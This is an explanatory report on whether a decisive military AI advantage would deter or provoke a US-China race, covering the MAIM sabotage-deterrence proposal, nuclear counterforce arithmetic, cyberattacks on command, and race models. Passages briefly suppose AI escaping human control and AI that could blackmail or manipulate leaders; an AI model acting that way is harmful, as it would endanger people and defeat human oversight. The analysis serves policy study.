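# Would a decisive AI weapon deter or provoke a great-power race, and which military AI would states limit?

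## The claim, and the terms it depends on

The great powers, above all the United States and China, are competing for military advantage in artificial intelligence (AI). Armed forces already use AI to steer drones, pick out targets, sort intelligence and probe an opponent's computer networks. Some strategists expect that the first state to build AI much more capable than people could arm itself so fast that no rival, even one with nuclear weapons, could resist it. They therefore predict that great powers will hold back from AI projects that offer a plausible path to such an edge, because rivals would sabotage or attack those projects. They expect the same powers to keep competing in drones, command systems and cyber tools.

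Both halves of the claim appear in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. Their chapter on deterrence covers "destabilizing" AI projects, meaning attempts by one state to dominate the others through AI. They expect rivals to respond to such attempts with sabotage, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. In their chapter on competitiveness, by contrast, they advise states to strengthen their armed forces with AI, and they treat large-scale drone production as nearly inevitable.

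*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, gives the clearest explanation of why the two kinds of AI are treated so differently. It grants that states live with many military disadvantages, which it calls "costly but bearable", but argues that the sole owner of superintelligence could probably dominate everyone else completely.

The claim is partly a forecast and partly advice. In Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the proponents of MAIM predict that it will become the default condition among states, though they write only that states "may be deterred from pursuing unilateral power altogether". Hendrycks and Khoja also recommend measures to stabilise the standoff, such as agreed escalation ladders and inspections of data centres. A reader can accept either the forecast or the advice without the other. The debate continues. *Superintelligence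 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, cites the original paper alongside objections from David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, from Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, and from several analysts at RAND, an American policy research organisation.

### How large an edge

A *decisive military advantage* is an edge large enough for one state to impose its will on its rivals, including those with nuclear weapons. Writers on AI more often use the term "decisive strategic advantage", but not all define it the same way. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean enough superiority to achieve military and economic dominance over the rest of the world. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also requires that the leading state be able to sustain its position indefinitely. A state that could disarm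 its rivals this year but not in five years might meet the first definition but would not meet the second.

Nuclear weapons split this range into two tiers. A nuclear power's *second-strike force*, the weapons it could still use after being attacked, protects it from conquest. *Strategic monopoly* is the upper tier, an edge so great that rivals' nuclear deterrents no longer protect them. A state would have this edge if it could find and destroy nearly all of a rival's missiles before launch and shoot down the rest. *Subnuclear dominance* is the lower tier, a sweeping military edge that leaves those deterrents intact. A state would have this if its drones and missiles could wreck a rival's bases and surface ships around Taiwan within days, but the rival could still destroy the state's cities.

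The value of the lower tier depends on what is at stake. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues that RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist James Fearon distinguishes "classical" military uses of advanced AI from anything that would end mutual nuclear vulnerability. Classical uses help an army take or defend ground against an opponent without nuclear weapons, or marginal territory against an opponent that has them. He thinks even a superb arms industry would give a state no great power to coerce nuclear-armed North Korea. Subnuclear dominance is therefore decisive only over matters for which the weaker state would not risk nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja describe both tiers, first stunning advantages on the battlefield and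 then a state that "might even undermine nuclear deterrence altogether".

Having such an advantage is also different from using it. *Demonstrating Restraint* uses the word "trampling" only for the case that foreign governments would fear most, in which the leading state uses its advantage to undermine another country's survival. The leader may not intend to do this, but its rivals have to decide what to do before they can find out.

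### The AI that might supply it

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. One such system could do the desk work of a programmer, a logistics officer and a chemist. *Superintelligence* (ASI) is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. For example, it could design in weeks a weapon that would take the best human engineers decades.

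In most accounts, *fully automated AI research*, in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers, comes between the two. Hendrycks and his co-authors call it "intelligence recursion" and distinguish it from today's use of AI to help people do research. They regard it as the most plausible route to dominance because it could turn a small lead into a large one. Wildeford and Delaney objected that China and the United States are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state whose research ran at machine speed might leap ahead even from a gap that small.

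Writers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. The editors of the RAND and Perry World House collection did not ask contributors to share a definition of AGI, and the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller includes self-improvement in his. His race to AGI therefore already involves self-improvement, which Hendrycks and his co-authors single out as the dangerous step.

Experts also disagree about whether the technology would give anyone the upper hand. Amadori and colleagues sort their views into three "doctrines". The dominance doctrine holds that the first state or company to build ASI will gain overwhelming power and keep control of what it built. According to the extinction doctrine, people will lose control of ASI, and humanity will then probably die out or never govern itself again. Under the replacement doctrine, AI will take over much human work but won't produce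 weapons that let one state prevail over all the others. MAIM draws on the dominance doctrine and, to some extent, the extinction doctrine. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even a racing state's allies would have reason to worry, since a loss of control would threaten them too.

### Racing, deterring and striking first

In an *arms race*, each state builds up its weapons in response to the other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with long-range missiles during the Cold War. Limits on such a race can lapse when a third party enters it. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), American concern about China's nuclear build-up, along with Russia's war in Ukraine, helped block an extension of New START. That treaty, the last to cap American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

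In a *security dilemma*, one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe and lead them to respond. This is one cause of arms races, and it can happen between states that would both rather be left alone. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (September 2026) describes an exchange over AI that comes close to a textbook case. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed that democracies keep as large a lead as possible over autocracies so that they would have room to slow down safely. China's Foreign Ministry complained of "narratives of threat". Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS that Beijing sees calls to slow development as an American effort to assert technological dominance.

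Races can also start from ambition. In the same week, President Trump described AI as a prize: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A state may compete for a prize whether or not it feels threatened.

*Deterrence* means persuading an opponent not to act by shaping what it expects to happen if it does. *Deterrence by denial* persuades the opponent that the act would fail. For example, a government that hides and hardens its data centres, and keeps spare ones, gives a saboteur little reason to try. *Deterrence by punishment* persuades the opponent that the act would bring it more harm than the act is worth, as when a nuclear power promises to answer an attack on its cities in kind. Mueller adds reassurance and reward, which make peace look better than it otherwise would.

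In this debate, "deterrence" has two opposing meanings. Mueller asks how the leading AI power could deter others from attacking its projects. Under MAIM, rivals try to deter the leading power from pursuing such projects at all. Their threat is closer to denial than to punishment, since the builder would lose what it was building. A measure that supports one kind of deterrence may therefore undermine the other. Hardened data centres, for example, help the leading power deter attacks but weaken its rivals' threat.

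A *preventive attack* aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities are the current example, and as Perry World House notes, they have not succeeded so far. A *pre-emptive attack* aims to strike before an attack that the attacker believes is imminent. The usual example is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, although historians dispute how imminent an Egyptian attack was. Mueller points out that the law may permit pre-emptive war but usually not merely preventive war. He defines preventive attack broadly to include cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination as well as missile strikes.

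Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM "preemption" and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. On Mueller's definitions both would count as preventive, because in neither case is the target about to strike. But Hendrycks and Khoja hold that a rival with sole access to ASI would be an imminent threat to other states' existence, and that a bid for dominance through ASI "can be considered an act of war". If governments came to share that view, they could present sabotage of a foreign laboratory as self-defence; otherwise, it would look like aggression against a state that had so far only done research.

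### What a state can do when a rival draws near

A government that believes a rival is approaching a decisive advantage has four broad responses, and it may combine them.

It can race, hoping to arrive first or at least not far behind. This is the familiar answer in American politics. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". A state can also race without trying to finish first. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might prefer a "fast follower" strategy, in which they would let American firms reach AGI, obtain the results by espionage, and then use the technology more effectively than its inventors. Wrecking the American effort would defeat that plan.

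It can threaten to disable the project if work goes beyond a certain point. MAIM depends on this response, and the forecast of restraint assumes that the threat will usually be enough.

A state can attack without waiting for a threat to work. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models.

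A state can also negotiate a limit that binds both sides. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses a formal model to test the usual objection, that each side would do better by cheating whatever the other did. The model compares what a state can expect from racing with what it can expect from a mutual moratorium on superintelligence. The result depends on variables such as each side's capacity, the size of the winner's advantage and the degree of uncertainty. In the model, a moratorium does not necessarily go against a state's self-interest, and it becomes more attractive the worse a state believes losing control of the AI would be. According to the paper, the room for such an agreement currently appears limited.

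Threats and negotiation can support each other. Hendrycks and Khoja expect wary governments to refuse any voluntary halt unless someone can detect and stop violations, and they think the power to sabotage would make an agreement enforceable.

### What has to be true

The claim that great powers will shun one kind of AI while racing in another rests on four premises.

1. The edge is attainable: some line of AI development could give one state a decisive military advantage over the others.
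2. Rivals can see it coming, early enough to act.
3. Rivals can stop it, and they would, even at the risk of retaliation.
4. States can tell the dangerous developments from the ordinary ones.

The half of the claim about restraint may require only that leaders believe the edge is attainable, even if it isn't. Mueller argues that stability depends less on what AGI can really do than on what leaders believe it can do. A government might sabotage a project that would never have produced a decisive weapon, and another government might hold back for fear of that. The premise about stopping a rival requires both the means and the will, since a state may be able to disable a foreign data centre but be unwilling to do it. The builder must also take the threat seriously, or the threat will not restrain it.

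Both halves of the claim depend on states being able to tell dangerous developments from ordinary ones. Without that ability, a state that meant to threaten only bids for dominance would end up threatening any large AI project, or would overlook a bid that resembled routine work. Hendrycks and Khoja offer fully automated AI research as the activity most worth deterring. This standard differs from the more familiar division between military and civilian technology. Under it, a private company's research system could be forbidden even with no weapon attached, while a factory producing armed drones by the hundred thousand would be permitted.

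## Whether AI could give one state a decisive edge over a nuclear power

The forecast of restraint depends first on whether the edge is attainable. Such an edge is often called a "wonder weapon". Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, puts the sudden appearance of one first in a list of dangers from AGI. This was testimony to a US Senate subcommittee by Jim Mitre of RAND, based on a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd. His example is an AI so good at exploiting holes in an enemy's computer defences that its owner could launch a "splendid first cyber strike", leaving the enemy unable to reply with cyberattacks. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* uses the term more broadly, for a capability that could also disable enemy command systems and outperform any weapon the enemy has.

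The attack in Mitre's example would leave the victim's nuclear missiles untouched. The victim could not hack back, but it could still destroy cities, so the attacker would have subnuclear dominance at most. According to James Fearon's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a state would need either a disarming strike or a near-perfect defence to gain a strategic monopoly.

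*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, an interview with two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, lists three ways AI might end deterrence: by locating and destroying all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once, by disabling its command networks, or by improving the attacker's missile defence. An attacker might also deceive the enemy's intelligence, or use AI to invent every later weapon first.

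### Finding and destroying the weapons

Nuclear powers protect part of their arsenals by hiding it. Submarines carry missiles under the ocean, and heavy trucks move others along roads and through forests. An attacker would have to locate and track them all and hit them at almost the same moment, because any crew that learned of the attack might launch. AI could help with *sensor fusion*, which means combining satellite images, sonar, radar and intercepted signals into one picture. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligent AI will find an adversary's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny autonomous drones.

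*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a blog post by pimpale, describes a scenario with more familiar weapons. The attacker already knows where all the defender's nuclear forces are, except for a handful of submarines. Missiles fired from submarines near the defender's coast, or weapons in orbit, reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while the defender's leaders need at least fifteen to assess the attack and order a reply. The scenario depends heavily on what the attacker is assumed to know, because a defender with mobile launchers, airborne bombers and buried stores of weapons has far more to hide than a few submarines.

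Fearon doubts that any attacker could have enough confidence in a plan for a disarming strike. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as intended at the first attempt, and nobody could rehearse it. The attacker could not learn from repeated use, the way managers of a national air traffic system learn from each day's flights. AI could run simulations, but they would rest on assumptions about the enemy that the attacker could not check, so it would be hard to tell a good forecast from a misleading one.

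The defender also has many ways to make the task harder, such as adding decoys and moving its forces at random. No AI, however intelligent, can predict a random choice that it cannot observe. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that, if AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could station missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, respectively, where enemy submarine-hunters could not reach them.

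Fearon draws on Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), but Geist goes further, arguing that the sensor-fusion problem may be computationally intractable. This means that the calculation grows so fast with the number of objects that no computer could finish it. But such results usually concern exact answers or the hardest cases, and an attacker might settle for a good approximation. Fearon's point about confidence doesn't depend on Geist being right.

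RAND researchers treat hiding versus finding as one of four "building block" competitions in warfare, according to the MIT Security Studies Program's page on *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. The others are quantity versus quality, centralised versus decentralised command, and cyber offence versus cyber defence. Both the hider and the finder can use AI. One state can use software to pick out another's missile trucks in satellite images, and the trucks' owner can use such software to test which camouflage works.

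In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 paper for Perry World House, University of Pennsylvania political scientist Alex Weisiger argues that hiding nuclear weapons is still easier than finding them, and that launching them is still easier than defending against them. Since a single successful strike could do intolerable damage, he finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders attempting to disarm a nuclear power.

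### How much accuracy would be enough

An attacker that is very likely to destroy any given warhead could still be unlikely to destroy them all. Suppose that a hypothetical state has 300 warheads at separate sites, and that an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, three warheads would survive. The chance that none survives is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the defender would be able to retaliate in about 95% of cases.

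If the probability rises to 0.999, the average number of surviving warheads falls to 0.3 and the chance that none survives rises to about 74%. The defender would still have roughly one chance in four of being able to fire at least one warhead. To reduce that risk to 1%, the attacker could fail no more than about once in 30,000 attempts. The attacker would also have to know its own accuracy. If planners believed the probability was 0.999 and it was really 0.9, about thirty warheads would survive, and the planners would learn this only after attacking.

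The defender's risk of losing its whole arsenal also depends on how it spreads out its weapons. Suppose the same 300 warheads sat on 30 launchers, ten on each, and the attacker destroyed each launcher with probability 0.99. On average three warheads would still survive, but the chance that none survived would rise to 74%, because the attacker would have only 30 targets to hit. A state is therefore easier to disarm if it has a small arsenal or keeps many warheads on a few submarines. Fearon likewise claims only that nuclear forces are safe if their owners have deployed them well.

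### Stopping the missiles that are left

The same arithmetic applies to a missile defence that has to work alone. If 300 warheads arrived and the defence stopped 99% of them, three would get through on average. Defence is easier for a state that has already struck first. In pimpale's scenario, missile defence makes the scheme viable because it only has to catch the few weapons that the first strike missed. In the illustrative case, an attacker that destroys each warhead with probability 0.99 and then intercepts 90% of the survivors has a 74% chance of escaping retaliation, the same as an attacker that destroys each warhead with probability 0.999 and has no missile defence. An imperfect defence may therefore alarm a rival that fears a first strike, even if the state building it considers it harmless.

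Fearon considers a perfect defence even less likely than a perfect first strike. A rival could use hypersonic missiles, or warheads that travel part of the way round the Earth in orbit, and both can change course unpredictably. Decoys would soon give the defending computers more objects than they could track. If the rival feared an AI might hijack its missiles in flight, it could program them before launch, using isolated machines, and never contact them again, though Fearon admits this would be dangerous.

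Agents could also smuggle small nuclear bombs into a country along drug-trafficking routes, or submarines could release nuclear-armed uncrewed vehicles near its ports. Fearon gives the real example of Russia's Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defence could stop. Russian worries about American missile defence, and about the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, seem to have contributed to its development.

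The same case shows that countermeasures can arrive slowly. The United States left the treaty in 2002, and President Putin announced the torpedo only in 2018. The delay did not matter because American defences were far too weak in those years. If AI improved defences within two or three years, a rival would have to respond much faster, probably with cruder methods such as hidden bombs, which its own leaders would find harder to control. Fearon himself warns that states might restore their deterrents in costly and dangerous ways.

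### Disabling command by cyberattack

An attacker who used a cyberattack against nuclear command would try to stop the order to fire, or the systems that carry it out, and would not need to find any submarines. The calculation so far has treated each warhead's fate as independent. Suppose instead that all 300 warheads depend on a single command link, and that a cyberattack has a 0.99 chance of breaking it. The average number of usable warheads is still three, but the chance that none is usable rises from 5% to 99%, because one failure would disable them all, however many there are.

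Nuclear powers guard against such a failure with backup links, alternative commanders and instructions written in advance. British missile submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister in case an attack destroys the government. A single flaw can also ruin the attacker's plan. If there is a 10% chance that one flaw in the attacker's sensors hides every submarine at once, the attack has at most a 90% chance of complete success, however accurate the missiles are.

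Fearon adds that the loss of command would be temporary. The attacker would have to physically destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before technicians restored the links. Damage to the weapons might last longer, but the defender could eventually repair or replace them. He recommends stricter *air-gapping* (keeping critical computers physically disconnected from outside networks) and strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes. Some messages must still travel by radio, so a state cannot isolate the whole system.

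Weisiger writes that an AI would have no reliable way around an air gap, though attackers have crossed air gaps before. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, reached machines with no internet connection, probably on USB drives that people carried in. But the attack took long preparation and disrupted only one plant for a while. Weisiger also points to the war in Ukraine, where Russia has had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal and has not disabled Ukrainian society.

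That record comes from attacks that people planned and ran, and only a limited number of people had the skills to run them. Mitre asked the senators to imagine a company announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human programmers. Such a model could search thousands of systems for weaknesses at once and prepare a different attack for each.

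Evaluations of AI models' hacking skills cover only part of what such an attack would require. Testers typically ask a model to find a flaw in a program, write code that exploits it, or work its way through a simulated network. Success shows that the model can perform the early steps of an attack like Mitre's. To disarm a state, it would also have to enter isolated military networks whose design is secret, stay hidden until the attack begins, and break the main and backup links at the same time. That secrecy also prevents outsiders from building an accurate copy of a rival's nuclear command system to test a model on. Even a perfect score would therefore be weak evidence that a model could disarm a nuclear power, though it could be good evidence of a threat to companies and public services.

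### Deceiving the people who would give the order

An attacker might also try to mislead a government until it was too late to respond. It could feed false readings to sensors to hide an attack, or stage an attack that appeared to come from a third country. pimpale includes staged attacks as a way to use up the minutes leaders have to decide. To disarm a state by deception alone, the attacker would have to fool everyone able to order or carry out a launch until the last weapon was gone.

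AI could make armed forces easier to deceive as they come to rely on it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites extensive evidence that skilled adversaries can manipulate today's most advanced models, and warns that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that attackers had already compromised its systems. But false information can also cause the launch that an attacker wants to prevent. A 2018 Government Executive article on RAND workshops about AI and nuclear risk describes a scenario in which commanders decide to strike on the advice of AI assistants that have received false data.

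Fearon says he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders and missile officers, and adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems in such a world. Weisiger argues that no message, however well worded, could persuade officials, soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests, and that people who suspected AI propaganda would probably resist more stubbornly. His argument is convincing about changing a nation's loyalties, but less reassuring about confusing a few dozen officers for twenty minutes, because they would not have to act against anything they believe in.

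### Inventing every later weapon first

The broadest argument for a decisive edge is that if AI could do the work of scientists and engineers far faster than people, the state that had it would be first to invent successive generations of weapons. Because this argument doesn't depend on any particular weapon, showing that one would fail doesn't refute it.

Fearon compares such reasoning to Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. If an AI can do anything that physics allows, no policy can protect against it. Racing to build one would also make little sense, he argues, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. He prefers to ask what a superintelligence could *not* do, such as send anything faster than light, predict a private coin toss, or forecast whether a war would escalate. He concedes that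 these limits are loose. An attacker would be unlikely to have certainty, but could still have a very large advantage.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether any state would get far enough ahead to gain a decisive edge. They picture AI progress as a series of capability levels. A state with level-30 AI might dominate a rival at level 15 but have no decisive edge over one at level 29. The outcome would then depend on the size of the lead, and the first state to reach AGI would not automatically win.

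The paper gives several reasons why a large lead would be hard to build. Developers at the frontier may get less and less improvement from each addition of computing power and data, while followers can train their own systems on the outputs of the leader's model, a method known as *distillation*. Followers can also steal the leader's *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and could then catch up almost at once if they had the skill to run and improve the model. When the paper appeared in 2025, AI companies generally rated at level two or three on a five-level security scale, on which only the top level would stop the highest-priority operations of a well-resourced state.

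The main reply, from Hendrycks and Khoja, is that fully automated research could widen a small lead. Each generation of AI would find more efficient ways to train its successor, so progress would no longer have to wait for new chips or more human researchers. Suppose one state is three months ahead when it fully automates its research, and its rate of progress then rises tenfold. By the time its rival automates research three months later, the leader will have made as much progress as it would have made in two and a half years at the old rate.

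*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts that gives this idea some support. More than half of them saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. These are opinions about something nobody has observed. The main question is whether each improvement makes the next one harder to find, which would slow progress and let the rival catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave this open, and note that the philosopher David Thorstad has argued against a rapid acceleration, while Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson have answered him. To keep a long lead, a state would also have to prevent theft, since a rival able to copy the newest model could continue improving it from there.

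### From a design to a working force

A state that designs better weapons than its rivals still has to build them. Fearon points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm requires factories, supply chains and thousands of small decisions by people with conflicting interests, and that an armed force must then learn to use the swarm. He suspects that the most important military gains from AGI will go to whichever state uses it to make its arms industry far more efficient, and he thinks a state's ability to do this depends more on its government and society than on AI.

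Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite similar work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier technologies with many uses and doubt that AI advances will quickly produce military dominance. On that view, strength depends mainly on having many of the weapons that matter. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes an example from the RAND report on the four competitions, in which a swarm of 950 cheap drones beats opponents that are individually better. Clever design would make up for such a gap in numbers only if the designer could also manufacture quickly.

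Aschenbrenner's scenario gives an idea of the scale. Factories making a million drones a day would need nearly three years to make a billion. AI-run factories might shorten this, but they would also take time to build, and rivals could watch the construction by satellite. A state that saw such a build-up would have months or years to disperse its missiles, add decoys or threaten war.

Most of these delays don't apply to software, which its owner can copy at once. A sudden lead in research would therefore probably show up first in cyberattacks, where Fearon expects the effects to be temporary. The most worrying possibility is that a nuclear power combines AI software with the accurate missiles it already owns. If AI disrupted a rival's command for an hour and also revealed where its launchers were, the attacker would not need years to build new weapons. Fearon's objection would still apply,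 because the disruption and the tracking would both have to work in the same hour against a system that nobody had tested.

### What a lesser edge would achieve

Fearon argues that subnuclear dominance has limited value against a nuclear power. He compares war between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. He compares a serious conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a growing risk of nuclear war. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so who cares more becomes at least as important as who has the better army.

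Fearon accepts that a state might gain a large advantage in a conventional war, at least in the short run, if it could find every intruder in its own networks and disable an enemy's command and surveillance. But if both sides could penetrate each other's networks, he thinks neither could be sure its weapons would work, and each might be a little less willing to start a war.

Weisiger doubts that AI would give a state a decisive edge even in conventional war. Opponents learn to act unpredictably, so the cleverest strategist still loses some of the time. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 succeeded through deception, but French and British generals could have cut off the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner. An AGI might have identified the same plan as the best available, but it would still have been a gamble. Weisiger also doubts that military victory would bring political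 control. The United States had ample military power in Iraq and Afghanistan but could not impose the governments it wanted. He has the same doubt about a nuclear monopoly, whereas according to Lawfare a state with one could demand tribute or annex territory. Weisiger's examples involve governing a hostile population, which a state would not have to do if it wanted only money or a rival's disarmament.

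### Acting on a belief

A government would need to be nearly certain that a disarming strike would work before launching one, but its rival would only have to think the strike might work to fear it. An AI advantage that would never persuade a cautious government to attack could therefore still alarm its rival.

In their work on AI and nuclear weapons, RAND researchers warned early on that one country's improved ability to target another's nuclear weapons could lead the second to consider building more of them or even striking first, according to Government Executive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that even the impression that an adversary could find their weapons might push nuclear powers towards hair-trigger alert. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is very unlikely and is more concerned about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

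Like Mueller, Mitre thinks that perceptions of AGI could matter as much as the technology itself. Some commentators already treat the advantage as a fact. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* says that the winner of the race to AGI will enjoy a near-infinite monopoly and that the logic of mutual destruction will no longer hold. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, is more careful. It examines the case for deterrence premise by premise. The first premise is that China will *expect* to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would lose power or that China would cease to be a great power.

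If Chinese leaders expected AI to give the United States a decisive edge, they would have reason to act whether or not Fearon was right about submarines and decoys. If they shared his view, an American lead would worry them much less. The same is true of American leaders considering a Chinese lead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) trace the danger of an all-out race to governments' expectation that the first state would gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

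## How the hope of a decisive edge can start a race

A government in a security dilemma can start a race if it believes that a rival may gain a decisive edge first and that coming second would be intolerable.

A country can usually tolerate getting an invention after its rival does. If it adopts a new type of aircraft five years later, it is weaker for five years and then catches up. People who hold the dominance doctrine expect AI to be different, because automated research would widen any lead. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's view that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", and an investor presentation in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. If the winner takes everything, a short delay can be as bad for a country as never having started.

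A state fears losing the race most when it distrusts what its rival would do with a decisive edge. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, advocates of racing most often worry that an authoritarian state would turn its lead into lasting world domination. A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, summarizes the argument as "if we don't build it, then they will", which would be worse. People who argue this way may want to stop, but they think stopping would only let someone else win.

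Governments also know little about their rivals' progress in AI. As *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out, they can count missiles and aircraft but not AI, and measurements of what AI can do are imprecise and often wrong. A cautious official may therefore plan for the worst case. If officials on both sides do this, each government sees the other hurrying and concludes that its fears were correct.

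### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this kind of competition. Several teams, which could be companies or countries, try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between zero and a maximum, *μ*, and then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

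A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. Teams don't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. The maximum skill level, *μ*, determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If *μ* is large, the most skilful team usually wins and skipping precautions gains little. If *μ* is close to zero, teams can win only by skipping precautions, so they take none.

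Armstrong and colleagues look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety slightly becomes slightly more likely to win, and the more it dislikes its rivals, the more that is worth to it. But it also becomes more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. With *n* teams, these effects balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). For two teams with maximum enmity and *μ* = 1, the safety level is 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time.

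The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when *μ* = 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer, while adding teams usually makes it more dangerous. But extra teams can make it safer when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

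Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger is lowest when competitors know nothing about where they stand in the race, a result they call surprising. A leader that knows a rival is close behind will drop precautions to stay in front. A leader that knows it is far ahead can be careful, but this added safety does not offset the added danger of close races.

That doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that ignorance drives a race, because the model covers a narrower case. Its teams are already racing and can't opt out, so it can show how a race becomes dangerous but not why a government would enter one. The model also assumes that the teams' guesses about one another are right on average. A real government might greatly overestimate its rival, and better information could then calm it.

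### When hurrying pays

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. The country that develops AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war between great powers. Two countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls below one half, to *x*.

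Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline pace. By accelerating, a country raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. The improvement is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), but it brings on the cost *c*. The country therefore gains from accelerating if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

For example, suppose first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2, and a country that keeps to the baseline pace while its rival accelerates has a 25% chance of winning. Accelerating raises a country's chance of winning by 25 percentage points whatever its rival does, which is worth 0.25 × 8 = 2. If the shared cost is 1, each country will accelerate whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. If the cost is 3, each country will keep to the baseline pace if it expects its rival to do the same, and accelerate if it expects its rival to accelerate.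 This is a *coordination game*, in which either outcome can last.

In this model, once a rival is accelerating, both countries face the danger anyway, so it gives neither a reason to slow down and hurrying is always the better choice. Fear of the danger can therefore prevent a race, but it cannot stop a country from joining one that has begun.

The condition also shows that the incentive to race depends on how much better it is to come first than second, not on the total value of AGI. If AGI cured diseases everywhere, *A* and *B* would rise equally and the incentive would not change. Abraham and colleagues mention that latecomers might benefit from the leader's work. If second place became more valuable than first, neither country in their model would have reason to hurry. A Chinese government that followed Mueller's "fast follower" strategy would be betting on something like this.

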